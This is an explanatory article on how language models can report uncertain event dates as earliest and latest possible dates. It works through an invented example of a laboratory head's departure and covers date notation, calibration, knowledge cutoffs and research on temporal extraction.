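# Reporting uncertain dates: when a language model should say "on or before" instead of naming a day

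## Single dates, bounds and ranges

People often ask language models when something happened, such as when a law took effect or when a company changed its chief executive. A model answers from text it saw in training or gets from a search tool, and that text often shows only that the event had happened by a certain day, or had not yet happened on another. Historians and archaeologists have long reported such limits as limits, but most software does not. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of systems that answer questions about time, reports that most of them treat every date as exact, even for events as loosely dated as the fall of Rome or the start of the Renaissance.

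In an invented example, an article dated 20 March 2026 says that the head of a research laboratory "has left" her post. Someone gives the article to a language model and asks when she left. The model answers, "She left on 20 March," using the article's date as the date of her departure. The article supports only the claim that she had left by that day, because "has left" would be true whether she went that morning, a week earlier or in February.

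The English present perfect places an event before the time of speaking without specifying the day. In "John has left his wife", an example discussed in Klein's *The present perfect puzzle*, the leaving could have happened one day or ten years earlier. English speakers reject "Yesterday, John has left his wife", although German and French allow the equivalent, so a reporter who knows the day has to switch to "left" to give it. A reporter who uses the present perfect may therefore know the date, but the reader has no basis for supplying one.

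### Event, publication and collection dates

The event date is the day the event in question happened. The publication date is the day a source came out, and the collection date is the day a person or program fetched or stored a copy of it. The question about the laboratory head concerns the event date, but the article gives only a publication date.

Publication dates can also be ambiguous. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), a statistical study of papers that evaluate language models, distinguishes the day a paper first went online from the nominal date of the journal issue. For example, a paper in a June issue may have been online since April. For some conference papers, the only recorded date may be a stand-in based on the date of the conference.

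Collection dates are easier to misread because they look recent. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) point out that fetching an old version of a page does not update its contents. A program can fetch an outdated copy today when a newer version was cached yesterday, so pages may not be collected in the order they were written. Commercial web-scraping services such as Diffbot and Firecrawl supply collection dates along with the text, though it is unclear how often these reach a model. In *Time and Space* (2026), a design for the memory of personal AI assistants, a later storage date likewise means that the system learned a fact later, and has no bearing on whether the fact is true.

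### Earliest and latest possible dates

The latest possible date is the upper bound on the event date, written as "on or before" that date. The earliest possible date is the lower bound, written as "on or after" that date. The range is all dates from the earliest to the latest, and it is open if one of them is unknown. The article about the laboratory head gives an open range, with 20 March as the latest possible date and no earliest one.

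A single date names one day, month or year as the event date. "She left in March" is a single date, and it is false if she left in February. A best estimate is the date or short period within the range that someone judges most likely, labelled as a judgement. The Library of Congress' *Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) Specification* (2019), a notation for catalogues and archives, can express a range and an estimate together. For example, "1950S2" means some year between 1900 and 1999, estimated to be 1950.

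Historians call the earliest possible date a *terminus post quem*, Latin for "limit after which", and the latest possible date a *terminus ante quem*, "limit before which". Suppose archaeologists find coins in a grave, two securely dated to 1588 and 1595 and the rest to somewhere between 1590 and 1625. Nobody could have buried a coin before it was minted, so the *terminus post quem* for the burial is 1595. Dating one of the older coins more precisely would not change this limit, but proof that one coin dates from 1625 would move it to 1625. Now suppose builders demolished part of some older foundations to make room for a city wall, which they finished in 650. The demolition happened in 650 or earlier, so 650 is its *terminus ante quem*. A dated article that mentions an event likewise sets a latest possible date for that event, although deriving and combining such limits requires some care.

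Bounds of this kind are common in ordinary news. For *Temporal Anchoring of Events for the TimeBank Corpus*, Reimers, Dehghani and Gurevych (2016) had two annotators date 1,498 events in 36 news documents. Where the text gave no exact day, the annotators narrowed the date with "after" and "before", so that an appointment "in 1996" became "after 1996-01-01 before 1996-12-31". Of the 872 events that took place on a single day, 55.73% received a precise date. The annotators could not name the day for the other 44% or so, even with the whole document available. Of all the one-day events, 16.63% had a limit on each side, 14.22% had only an "after", and 13.42% had only a "before", which is the form needed for the article of 20 March.

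The word "bound" causes a confusion of its own. "On or before 20 March" is an upper bound on the date, but it is a lower bound on how long ago the event happened. Let E be the event date, L the latest possible date and N the day on which someone asks. Then

E ≤ L, and therefore N − E ≥ N − L.

If someone asks on 30 March, the laboratory head left at least ten days ago. Her time in office has an upper bound instead. If she took up the post on day S, she held it for E − S days, which is at most L − S. The phrase "the lower bound is 20 March" is therefore ambiguous until the speaker names the quantity. A model that turns "at least ten days ago" into "on or after 20 March" has the direction backwards, since the correct conversion is "on or before 20 March".

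### Why "on 20 March" needs a further premise

The article supports "on or before 20 March" if the reporter was right that the departure had taken place and the article appeared on 20 March, because nobody can truthfully report a completed departure before it happens. Concluding "on 20 March" also requires that the reporting lag (the time between an event and the first source that reports it) was less than a day and that this article was among the first reports.

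Readers assume that undated events happened within a certain period, which Pustejovsky and Stubbs (2011) call the "narrative container" in *Increasing Informativeness in Temporal Annotation*. They put it at about 24 hours, or one business day, for a printed newspaper, two to ten hours for a newswire article, and a week or more for weekly and monthly publications. When three annotators estimated the period for each of 183 articles, all three agreed in 95 cases and disagreed completely in only six. Monday papers caused trouble because the annotators could not always tell whether the news came from Sunday or from the previous business day. The assumption is reasonable, but it does not justify the date "on 20 March" for an event reported in that day's morning paper, because the 24 hours before the paper appeared fall mostly on 19 March.

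Of the one-day events in the documents studied by Reimers and colleagues, 421 happened on the document's date and 292 at least a day earlier; nearly all the others were still in the future. Excluding future events, the document's date was right for 59%, so a model that always gave that date would be wrong for about two in five. The count includes events whose day the text made clear, so it is only a rough guide to cases like "has left". The annotators also found such cases hard. When they disagreed about a one-day event, it was usually about whether it had happened on the day of writing or before.

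"On or before 20 March" is at least as probable as "on 20 March", because a departure on 20 March makes both statements true. It is also less precise, so a reader who needs a day for a timeline may prefer a best estimate alongside the bound.

### Coarse dates, approximate dates and bounds

Coarse dates, approximate dates and bounds are all inexact, but they mean different things. A coarse date such as "in March" names a long period with a definite start and end. An approximate date such as "around 20 March" allows for earlier and later days without setting a definite limit on either side. A bound such as "on or before 20 March" sets a definite limit on one side only. The Library of Congress date notation has a separate form for each. According to Dublin Core's *Extended Date/Time Format*, the international date standard ISO 8601-2 adopted this notation in 2019.

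| Wording | Notation | Days it allows |
|---|---|---|
| in March 2026 | 2026-03 | any day from 1 to 31 March |
| around 20 March 2026 | 2026-03-20~ | days near 20 March, before or after |
| on or before 20 March 2026 | [..2026-03-20] | 20 March or any earlier day |

Only the last row fits the article. "In March" wrongly excludes a departure in February and allows one on 25 March, after the article was published. "Around 20 March" also allows days after publication, and it suggests that the departure was recent. The notation also uses a question mark after a date that may be wrong. This kind of doubt concerns the reliability of the source, and it can apply to a precise day as easily as to a range.

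Software that needs a number for every date tends to erase the differences between single dates, bounds and ranges. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026), which describes a system for finding passages about a given time, treats a bare year as 15 June of that year unless the text also gives a fuller date in that year. It converts "before" a given month into an interval that starts three years earlier. Both conventions are workable for ranking passages, but if a later step reported the stored values as facts, "in 1996" would become 15 June 1996, and an open range would gain an earliest possible date that no source had given.

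### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. To check it for dates, one collects all the statements to which a model attached a confidence of, say, 80%, and looks up the true event dates. Each statement allows a set of days: one day for "on 20 March", many for "on or before 20 March". The model is calibrated at that level if the true date falls within the allowed set about 80% of the time. In symbols, with D for the allowed set and p for the stated confidence,

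P(E ∈ D | stated confidence = p) = p.

Calibration is measured over many statements, because a single answer can only be right or wrong. Suppose a model named the document's date for each of the 713 present or past one-day events in the study by Reimers and colleagues, with 95% confidence every time. It would be right 59% of the time, which makes it overconfident by 36 percentage points. If it stated 59% confidence instead, it would be calibrated overall, although its dates would be no more accurate. Calibration also doesn't measure precision. An answer such as "at some time in the last hundred years" can deserve full confidence and still be too vague to be useful.

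Language models tend to be overconfident. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly stated confidences between 80 and 100%, usually in multiples of five. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 points on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Those models got only 16 to 29% of the questions right, so stronger models may not show a gap of the same size, and the test does not isolate questions about dates. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains overconfidence by arguing that a model learns from text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

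### Knowledge cutoff and recent events

A model's knowledge cutoff is the approximate date at which its training data ends. Some developers give more than one date. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025. A 2026 version of the page listed one model with both cutoffs in January 2026 and another with cutoffs five months apart. Such gaps probably arise because people keep writing about an event for years, while data that ends soon after the event contains only the first reports.

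Outsiders often know a model's cutoff only as a bound. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the release date is a strict upper bound on the cutoff, provided that nobody adds newer information through the model's standing instructions. The model's own account is poor evidence. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the date at which the answers suddenly got worse. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, in line with the developer's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model's own answer was November 2023. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, but the developer's stated cutoff was July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021.

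Models differ in what they do beyond that point. After the last drop in accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95.1% of the questions, whereas GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32.2% and attempted the rest. For questions about years after the cutoff, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "stale recall", an answer that used to be true, from confabulation, an invented one. Of the six models in that study, Llama-2 had the earliest cutoff and produced the most of both. Accuracy was also lower on recent claims in an older measurement, *RealFactBench* (2025), where GPT-4o correctly judged 70.07% of claims from before 2024 and 48.74% of those from after 2025.

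A search tool helps, but a recent event has few sources. On 21 March the first report may be the only one, and the model has no memory of the event to check it against. A profile of the laboratory head or an official record may give her last day months later.

A model may also treat an earlier year as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, had models continue phrases of the form "In 2027 there" and recorded the first year for which a present or future verb became more likely than a past one. Across 13 models without further training as assistants, that year was on average 0.85 years away from the training cutoff. When the prompt stated a different current year, models changed their answer to what year it was in 94.6% of cases, but changed their choice of tense to match in only 1.7%. The experiments did not involve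 dating events from articles, but they show that a model can state today's date correctly while its use of tense still reflects an earlier year.

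## Working out the earliest and latest possible date

The article of 20 March gives only a latest possible date for the laboratory head's departure. An earlier source can supply the other end of the range. Suppose that the laboratory's website has a staff page, dated 3 March 2026, on which she appears as head. Suppose also that the person asking stored a copy of the article on 2 April. The procedure has four steps:

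1. Record the date of each source and which kind of date it is.
2. Write down what was true on that date if the source is right.
3. Turn that statement into an earliest or a latest possible date for the event.
4. Take the latest of the earliest possible dates and the earliest of the latest possible dates.

In the example, 3 and 20 March are publication dates and 2 April is a collection date. She was head on 3 March and had left by 20 March, so 3 March is the earliest date she could have left and 20 March is the latest. The stored copy shows only that the article existed on 2 April, so whatever it correctly reports had happened by then.

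For the last step, let a₁, a₂ and so on be the earliest possible dates from the various sources, and l₁, l₂ and so on the latest possible dates. If all of them are correct, the event date E satisfies

max(a₁, a₂, …) ≤ E ≤ min(l₁, l₂, …).

There is one earliest possible date, 3 March, and there are two latest possible dates, 20 March and 2 April. The range is therefore 3 to 20 March, which is 20 − 3 + 1 = 18 days. The collection date of 2 April doesn't narrow the range, because anything that had happened by 20 March had also happened by 2 April. The range includes both end dates, since she could have been on the page on the morning of 3 March and left that afternoon.

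*Temporally Anchored Relation Extraction* (Garrido, Peñas and colleagues, 2012) explains why to use the tightest bounds. If something began after each of two dates, the later date is closer to the true start. Another correct source can only narrow the range or leave it unchanged. Ten more articles from April would leave the range at 18 days, but one from 12 March that still described her as head would cut it to nine.

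When the publication date is missing, the collection date gives the latest possible date. If the article had no date, the latest possible date would be 2 April and the range would grow to 31 days. A collection date can't be used as the earliest possible date. A copy of the staff page fetched on 2 April does not show that she was head that day, because the text may be much older.

### Turning statements into bounds

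If an article reports that something has happened, the article's date is the latest possible date for the event. In an article dated 20 March, "the former head of the laboratory" shows, just as "has left" would, that the person left the post on or before 20 March. Cassidy and Ji (2014) observe in *Analysis and Refinement of Temporal Relation Aggregation* that "former" and "ex-" in news text describe the situation on the day of writing. A job title without such a marker is a less reliable guide to who held the post that day. One of their examples, from a document of August 2010, mentions "Chinese President Jiang Zemin" in a sentence about a state visit in November 2000. He was president at the time of the visit, but not when the document appeared.

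A report that something has not happened yet gives an earliest possible date. If an article dated 10 March contains the sentence "She will leave on 31 March", she was still in post on 10 March, so that is the earliest date she could have left. She might leave before or after 31 March, so the planned day is neither an earliest nor a latest possible date. A description of a situation that the event would have ended, such as a staff page that lists her, also gives an earliest possible date.

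A relative phrase such as "last week" gives both the earliest and latest possible dates, counted from the day of writing. In an article written on Friday 20 March 2026, "She left last week" points to Monday 9 to Sunday 15 March. If the week starts on Sunday, the range is 8 to 14 March, and a cautious range that allows for both is 8 to 15 March. If the phrase is in a quotation, the dates are counted from the day of the interview. A colleague who said on Friday 13 March that she "left last week" meant the week of 2 March.

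Some documents need several reference dates. In *CUNY BLENDER TAC-KBP2011 Temporal Slot Filling System Description*, Artiles, Li and colleagues (2011) discuss a chronology of the carmaker Chrysler in which each entry has its own date. The entry for 6 August 2007 reports that Tom LaSorda "becomes vice chairman", and the present tense refers to that day, whatever the date of the whole document. Their system splits such documents into blocks and gives each block its own reference date.

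Bounds can also come from related facts. For posts that people hold one after another, Cassidy and Ji used Wikipedia's lists of predecessors and successors. A news story that named Kim Choongsoo as governor of South Korea's central bank gave the latest date by which the term of his predecessor, Lee Seong-tae, could have ended. Likewise, an article of 18 March naming somebody else as head of the laboratory would bring the latest possible date forward to 18 March, provided the laboratory never has two heads at once.

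| Evidence | Bound on the departure | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Staff page of 3 March lists her as head | on or after 3 March | the list was correct on 3 March |
| Article of 20 March: "has left" | on or before 20 March | the sentence dates from 20 March and she had really gone |
| Article of 20 March: "left last week" | 9 to 15 March | the reporter wrote on 20 March and counts weeks from Monday |
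| Article of 10 March: "will leave on 31 March" | on or after 10 March | she was still in post that day |
| A model recalls the departure without searching | on or before the model's release date | the memory is true and did not come from the prompt |
| No source mentions a departure | none | – |

### A model's memory, its prompt and silence

If a language model correctly recalls an event without searching, it learned of the event in training, so the event happened before the training data ended. But the developer's stated cutoff is not a safe latest possible date. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. They looked for the first month in which a model's accuracy had fallen to its later, lower level. That month was June 2026 for both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (stated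 cutoff 16 February 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (stated cutoff 30 April 2026), so both models had apparently learned some facts from after their stated cutoffs. One possible reason, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* mentions, is that a stated cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, while the developer collects data on users' preferences later.

A model can know individual facts from months in which it does badly overall, so the measured month is not a firm limit either. The release date is a firmer one. Sol was released on 9 July 2026 and Astra on 3 September 2026. If Astra recalled the laboratory head's departure, that would support "on or before 3 September 2026", but the article of 20 March already sets an earlier limit.

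When a developer publishes both a "reliable" cutoff and a training data cutoff, the training data cutoff is the better choice for a latest possible date. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but its training data runs to July 2025, so the model's output may well include information from April. The cutoff a model states for itself is no safer than the reliable one, because Pęzik and colleagues found that it is often too early.

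Memory of a lasting situation supports even weaker conclusions about dates. If a model recalls her as head, some text in its training data described her that way, but the text may be years old. The memory therefore does not show that she was still head when the data ended, and it gives an earliest possible date only if somebody can identify and date the text.

Information in a model's prompt is a separate source with its own date. In August 2026, Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog a notice written for Claude models about the suspension of access to two of them on 12 June and its restoration on 1 July. Both events came after the training data ended, and according to the notice, Claude "knows about them only from this notice". A model with such a prompt can give the exact dates of these events, but its answer reveals nothing about its training data.

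A model's never having heard of a departure does not show that none took place, so it gives no firm bound on the date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that models may not know of events after their cutoffs, and they also miss a great deal from before them. Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 37% of Li and colleagues' questions about January 2025, the last month before its accuracy dropped, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. If the model guessed at random whenever it did not know, it knew about 16% of the answers, since (0.37 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.16. Many of these facts were obscure, such as monthly price movements, and a model would presumably know more about famous events.

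A search that finds no report before 20 March also does not prove that she was still in post on 19 March, because the first reporter may have been slow or the search incomplete. The lack of earlier reports can make some days in the range more likely than others, which affects the best estimate but not the earliest and latest possible dates.

### How bounds fail

The arithmetic is simple, and most errors come from the dates used in it. An outdated staff page gives a false earliest possible date. If the laboratory head left on 27 February but her name stayed on the page until April, the version dated 3 March would wrongly suggest that she left on or after that day. The page's date may only show that somebody corrected a telephone number, or that the website prints the current day on every page. Other recent changes to the staff list are better evidence that somebody had checked it.

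Software makes a similar mistake with old facts in new documents. Cassidy and Ji examined a system that dated facts about people and companies, using questions from a 2013 evaluation by the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), run by the US standards agency NIST. For 116 of 271 questions, the system's answer depended on a mention that it wrongly took as proof that a fact still held after it had ended. Their example is a text from April 2010 about a book in which Marilyn Monroe reflects on her "third husband Arthur Miller". A system could easily conclude that the couple were still married in 2010, although they divorced in 1961.

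A page that has been edited without a change to its date can give a false latest possible date. Suppose an article about the laboratory first appeared on 12 March, and an editor added "she has since left" on 20 March without changing the date. A reader would conclude that she left on or before 12 March, but she may have left on 18 March. If the page does not give the revision date, the only safe latest possible date is the day somebody collected the copy. Earlier stored copies may show when the sentence appeared.

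A planned event reported as done has the same effect. A newspaper may print "Laboratory head leaves" on 20 March when she has only announced that she will go in June. "Has resigned" can be true on the day she hands in her notice, months before her last day at work. Anyone working out a range must therefore first decide which event the question is about. *GRAVITY* (2026), a memory system for long conversations, includes an instruction to label plans and future events separately when a model extracts events from text. The label helps only if the original text makes clear that the event is planned.

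Time zones can move a bound by a day. If the laboratory is in Tokyo and its head leaves at 8 a.m. on 21 March, it is 7 p.m. on 20 March in New York. A New York reporter can truthfully write on 20 March that she has left, although she left on the 21st, Tokyo time. A model can account for this by converting the time of publication to the time zone of the event or, if the time is unknown, by allowing an extra day.

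Software misreads relative and incomplete dates when it counts from the wrong day. *Time as Structure* (2026) extracts dates from legal documents with HeidelTime, an older program that uses a document's date to complete phrases like "by 31 March". The documents in the collection had no dates, so HeidelTime used one fixed date for all of them and placed a date from a 1984 text in 2020. The developers instead used the earliest full date in each document, which worked for 43 of 45. That date is still an estimate, since a legal text may open by citing an older decision.

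Copied errors can make a wrong bound look well supported. If five websites reprint one agency report, they count as one source, and any mistake in the report appears in all five. A mistake about one fact can also cause mistakes about related facts. In the study by Cassidy and Ji, the system took a sentence about "Francophonie president Abdou Diouf", which referred to his role in an international organisation, as evidence that he was still president of Senegal. It therefore dated the start of his successor's term too late and rejected a source that correctly gave 2000.

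### When the bounds contradict each other

Bounds contradict each other when the earliest possible date falls after the latest. Suppose a later version of the staff page, dated 25 March, still lists the laboratory head. She would then have left on or after 25 March and on or before 20 March, which is impossible. At least one source is wrong, or someone has misread it.

The article puts her departure on or before 20 March, and the page puts it on or after 25 March. A model should not swap these limits and report "between 20 and 25 March", because 21 to 24 March are the only days that both sources exclude.

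A better response is to check first whether the sources concern the same event, since she may have left and returned, or one source may refer to her resignation and the other to her last day. The next step is to check the dates themselves and whether anybody closer to the event, such as the laboratory's press office, gave a date. If the 25 March page is out of date, discarding it restores the range of 3 to 20 March. But the 3 March page comes from the same website, and a laboratory that was slow to update its list in late March may have been slow earlier in the month too. Unless another source supports the 3 March bound, the safer answer is "on or before 20 March". If nothing settles the conflict, an honest answer gives both claims and their sources.

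Human annotators also produced impossible combinations of dates in 56 of the reference answers they prepared for the 2013 evaluation, and the organisers discarded those answers. Cassidy and Ji traced 20 of them to a wrong label for the relation between a fact and a date, 13 to conflicting information, eight to vague time phrases, and seven to facts with more than one instance, presumably such as two separate terms in office. The remaining eight had other causes.

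Automatic systems have often resolved conflicts between pieces of evidence by favoring the one with higher confidence. The method of Artiles and colleagues sorts the evidence from most to least confident and adds each item only if the result is still possible. A mistake made with high confidence can therefore exclude correct evidence later in the list. Cassidy and Ji describe a system that read a 2010 report about Kyrgyzstan's "former Prime Minister Igor Chudinov" as evidence that he was still in office, and then rejected a correct report from October 2009. After they added a rule for "former", the system recovered the right date.

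The lack of a contradiction is only weak evidence that the range is right. If she left on 6 March but an outdated page from 12 March still lists her, the combined range is 12 to 20 March, which looks plausible but excludes the true date.

### Four dates for a state that lasts

A departure happens on one day, but a term of office has a start and an end, and either can be uncertain. In 2011 a TAC task on building databases from text, called temporal slot filling, introduced answers with four dates for such facts. The state began between t1 and t2 and ended between t3 and t4, so that

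t1 ≤ start ≤ t2 and t3 ≤ end ≤ t4.

Any of the four limits can be open. Papers do not number them consistently. Artiles and colleagues define t1 and t3 as the limits on the beginning, but their worked examples use the order given here. Cassidy and Ji also use this order, as do Garrido and colleagues.

Suppose a biography adds that the laboratory head took up her post in 2021. Each source then gives up to four dates, and a dash marks any date that the source leaves open.

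| Evidence | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography: took up the post in 2021 | 1 Jan 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 1 Jan 2021 | – |
| Staff page of 3 March 2026: is head | – | 3 Mar 2026 | 3 Mar 2026 | – |
| Article of 20 March 2026: has left | – | 20 Mar 2026 | – | 20 Mar 2026 |
| Combined | 1 Jan 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 3 Mar 2026 | 20 Mar 2026 |

The staff page limits both ends of her term, because somebody who is in office on 3 March started by then and had not left before then. The last row takes the latest t1 and t3 and the earliest t2 and t4:

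(max t1, min t2, max t3, min t4).

According to Cassidy and Ji, the combined row is possible and correct if the state has one start and one end and every row is possible and correct. A row is possible if t1 ≤ t2, t3 ≤ t4 and t1 ≤ t4. The state lasted at least t3 − t2 and at most t4 − t1, so she was head for at least four years and two months, and for less than five years and three months.

Evidence about a whole month or year needs more care than evidence about a single day. If someone was head at some time in March, they started by 31 March and left on or after 1 March. If they were head throughout March, they started by 1 March and left on or after 31 March. The rules of Garrido and colleagues apply the narrower bounds to both cases, which is too strict for "at some time in March". For a single day, both cases give the same bounds.

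The same form can hold one-day events. *Predicting Event Time by Classifying Sub-Level Temporal Relations* (Cheng and Miyao, 2020) gives the start and the end of such an event the same two limits, so the departure's start and end would both be (3 March, 20 March). The four dates alone don't show whether an event happened on one day or lasted up to 18 days, so a database has to record that separately.

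The four-date form also cannot record how the start and end dates depend on each other. If she served exactly five years, her start date would determine her end date, but the four dates don't show this. Repeated events, such as monthly payments, need a separate set of four dates for each occurrence.

### Systems that predict the four dates

The first systems read one sentence or date at a time and then combined the results. Artiles and colleagues trained theirs to label each date near a fact as the fact's start, its end, a time when it held, its full range, or unrelated. They obtained 51,404 training examples by matching web pages against start and end dates in Freebase, a public database. Their best score was 0.640 out of 1 when the organisers supplied the correct facts, and 0.228 when the system also had to find the facts. The scoring gave partial credit for close dates.

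Using dates from the text did not always help. Garrido and colleagues first assumed that every fact in a document was true on the document's date. This achieved 69% of the score that perfect dating would have given for the facts their system found. When they also used dates from the text, the figure fell to 60%. They attributed the drop to the difficulty of deciding how a date relates to a fact, such as whether it marks the start of a marriage (when it appears beside "married") or the end (beside "divorced").

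*Event Time Extraction and Propagation via Graph Attention Networks* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that predicts the four dates from whole documents. Annotators read 182 documents, mostly news, and gave four dates to each of 2,084 events. Of these 8,336 dates, 2,278 were open. More than 78% of the events had no explicit time in their immediate context, so the system had to carry information from one event to another.

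It did this by linking events that shared a participant or, in a second version, events whose order another program had recognised. A neural network passed information along the links, then estimated how likely each date in the document was to fill each of the four places for every event. The system filled each place with the most likely date, or left it open if the estimate fell below a threshold.

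One document reports that a Malaysian court refused on 18 April 2003 to overturn the conviction of the politician Anwar Ibrahim. The words around "appeal" don't give a date for it, but the refusal dates its end to 18 April 2003. Anwar was dismissed in September 1998, before his arrest and the appeal, so the appeal began on or after 1 September 1998.

The table shows how many of the four dates each method got exactly right on 51 test documents.

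| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Document's date as latest start and earliest end | 26.90% |
| Human-marked times in the same sentence | 39.21% |
| The same, copying from the previous event where there is none | 46.20% |
| Neural model of the whole document, without links | 48.84% |
| With links by order in time | 55.56% |
| With links by shared participants | 55.84% |

The links added seven percentage points, but the best version still got more than two in five dates wrong, even though people had already marked the events and time phrases for it. About 4% of its answers were impossible, such as an earliest date that fell after the latest. Wen and colleagues left fixing these to future work. The system also could not do some simple arithmetic, such as adding nine years to the 14 April 2003 start of a prison sentence to work out that it ended no later than April 2012.

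Cheng and Miyao used a stricter measure that required the whole answer to match. Their system was right for 24.6% of events in a test set of 20 articles and 43.2% in an easier set of nine. Their annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.55 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All these systems were much weaker than current language models, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model could do today.

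Several recent systems use language models to extract dates but store less about uncertainty. *ATOM* (2025), which builds databases of facts from text, keeps one start and one end for each fact. Its instructions turn "John Doe is no longer the CEO of X on 01-01-2026" into an end date of 1 January 2026. The same rule would turn the laboratory head's "on or before 20 March" into 20 March. *TimelineAgent* (2026) collects events from many documents into a timeline and uses each document's date to work out relative phrases, but gives each event a single timestamp.

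*IA-RAG* (2026), a system for answering questions about time, comes closer to reporting a range. It stores every time phrase as an interval and can mark that interval as uncertain. An appointment "in 1995" is stored as 1 January to 31 December 1995 with the mark, because it happened on one day that year. A state that lasted through 1995 gets the same dates without the mark. The mark lets a reader tell a range of possible days from the full length of a state. A phrase such as "until 1995" gets an interval with an unknown start.

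Another approach uses probabilities instead of fixed limits. Eggert (2026), in *PAA*, represents uncertain times as normal distributions and calculates how likely one event is to precede or overlap another. This suits vague phrases such as "shortly before". But a normal distribution never reaches zero, so on its own it would allow some chance that the laboratory head left after the article reported her gone.

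### Writing ranges in the Extended Date/Time Format

The Library of Congress date notation can record the earliest and latest possible dates. Square brackets mean one of the dates listed, and two dots include every date in between, so [2026-03-03..2026-03-20] means that the departure happened on one unknown day in that range. A slash marks a period with a start and an end, so 2026-03-03/2026-03-20 would mean that the departure lasted 18 days.

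| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [2026-03-03..2026-03-20] | one day from 3 to 20 March |
| [2026-03-03..] | 3 March or some later day |
| {2026-03-03..2026-03-20} | every day from 3 to 20 March |
| 2026-03-03/2026-03-20 | a period from 3 to 20 March |
| 2021/ | a period that began in 2021, with an unknown end |
| 2021/.. | a period that began in 2021, with an open end |
| 2026-03-XX | an unspecified day in March |

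The blank end and the two dots have different meanings. "2021/" suits a laboratory head who has left on an unrecorded date, while "2021/.." suits one who is still in post. The dots don't prove that the person is still in post, because the specification also allows them when a date is unspecified for any other reason. Some databases can't record this difference. *Temporal Reasoning with Large Language Models Augmented by Evolving Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses one symbol for both unknown and open-ended limits, so a program reading its records could not tell from the symbol whether somebody had left.

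The notation can also mark doubt about part of a date. A mark placed directly before the day, as in "2026-03-~11", applies only to the day. A percent sign means both uncertain and approximate.

A slash interval holds one date at each end. For example, "2021/2026-03" describes a term that began some time in 2021 and ended some time in March 2026, but it cannot show that the term ended between 3 and 20 March. Recording the earliest and latest possible dates for both the start and the end takes two expressions, [2021-01-01..2021-12-31] for the start and [2026-03-03..2026-03-20] for the end. Bracketed ranges belong to level 2, the most advanced of the format's three levels, and software that supports only the lower levels may not read them. Older records can also cause trouble, because the 2012 draft used "unknown" and "open" where the current version uses a blank and two dots.

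## What is lost when a range becomes a single date

The staff page and the article leave 18 possible days for the laboratory head's departure, from 3 to 20 March. If each day is equally likely, any single date has a 1 in 18 chance (5.6%) of being right. A model that named one day for each of a thousand similar departures would get about 944 of them wrong.

Some wrong dates are closer to the truth than others. If e is the true day in March and d is the day named, the average error in days is

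The mean of |e − d| over the 18 days from e = 3 to e = 20 is (|3 − d| + |4 − d| + … + |20 − d|) / 18.

For 20 March, the possible errors run from 0 to 17 days and add up to 153, so the average is 153 / 18 = 8.5 days. For 11 March, they run from 0 to 8 days if the true date is 11 March or earlier, and from 1 to 9 days if it is later. They add up to 81, so the average is 81 / 18 = 4.5 days.

| Date named | Chance of being right | Chance of being within three days | Average error | Largest error |
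|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 5.6% | 22% | 8.5 days | 17 days |
| 11 March | 5.6% | 39% | 4.5 days | 9 days |
| 20 March | 5.6% | 22% | 8.5 days | 17 days |

11 March and 12 March do equally well, because the middle of the range falls between them. For n equally likely days, naming the last day gives an average error of (n − 1)/2 days, and naming the middle gives about n/4. For a whole year, those averages are 182 and 91 days. Naming the middle day roughly halves the average error, but that day is no more likely to be right than the last one.

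Treating every day in the range as equally likely is only a starting assumption. Newspapers report most news quickly, so the days just before the article may be more likely, and 20 March may be a better guess than it appears in the table. But a reader who sees only "20 March" can't judge how good the guess is, because the answer doesn't show that other days were possible. A reader who sees "3 to 20 March" knows that any guess within the range is off by at most 17 days.

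### Errors in order and duration

People often want a date so they can compare it with another one. Suppose the laboratory's main funder announced a budget cut on 12 March. If the departure is stored as 20 March, the announcement comes first, and a reader may conclude that the cut drove her out. But the sources do not settle the order. Only eight of the 18 possible days, 13 to 20 March, fall after the announcement, so there is a 44% chance that she left after it, a 50% chance that she left before it, and a 6% chance that she left the same day. Storing 11 March instead would reverse the order without any new evidence.

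When both dates are uncertain, sorting events by their latest possible dates can put them in the less likely order. Suppose the deputy head also left, sometime between 10 and 19 March. Sorting puts the deputy first, on 19 March, and the head second, on 20 March. If every day in each range is equally likely and the two departures are unrelated, there are 18 × 10 = 180 equally likely combinations. The head left first in 115 of them (64%), the deputy left first in 55 (31%), and they left on the same day in the other ten.

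Errors in a date carry over to durations calculated from it. If the head's successor started on 1 April, subtracting 20 March gives a gap of 12 days. The true gap was between 12 and 29 days, so 12 is the shortest possible. If each possible date is equally likely, the average is 20.5 days. Using 20 March also gives the longest possible length for the head's own term. An error of a week or two hardly matters for a term of about five years, but the true gap could be more than twice the calculated 12 days.

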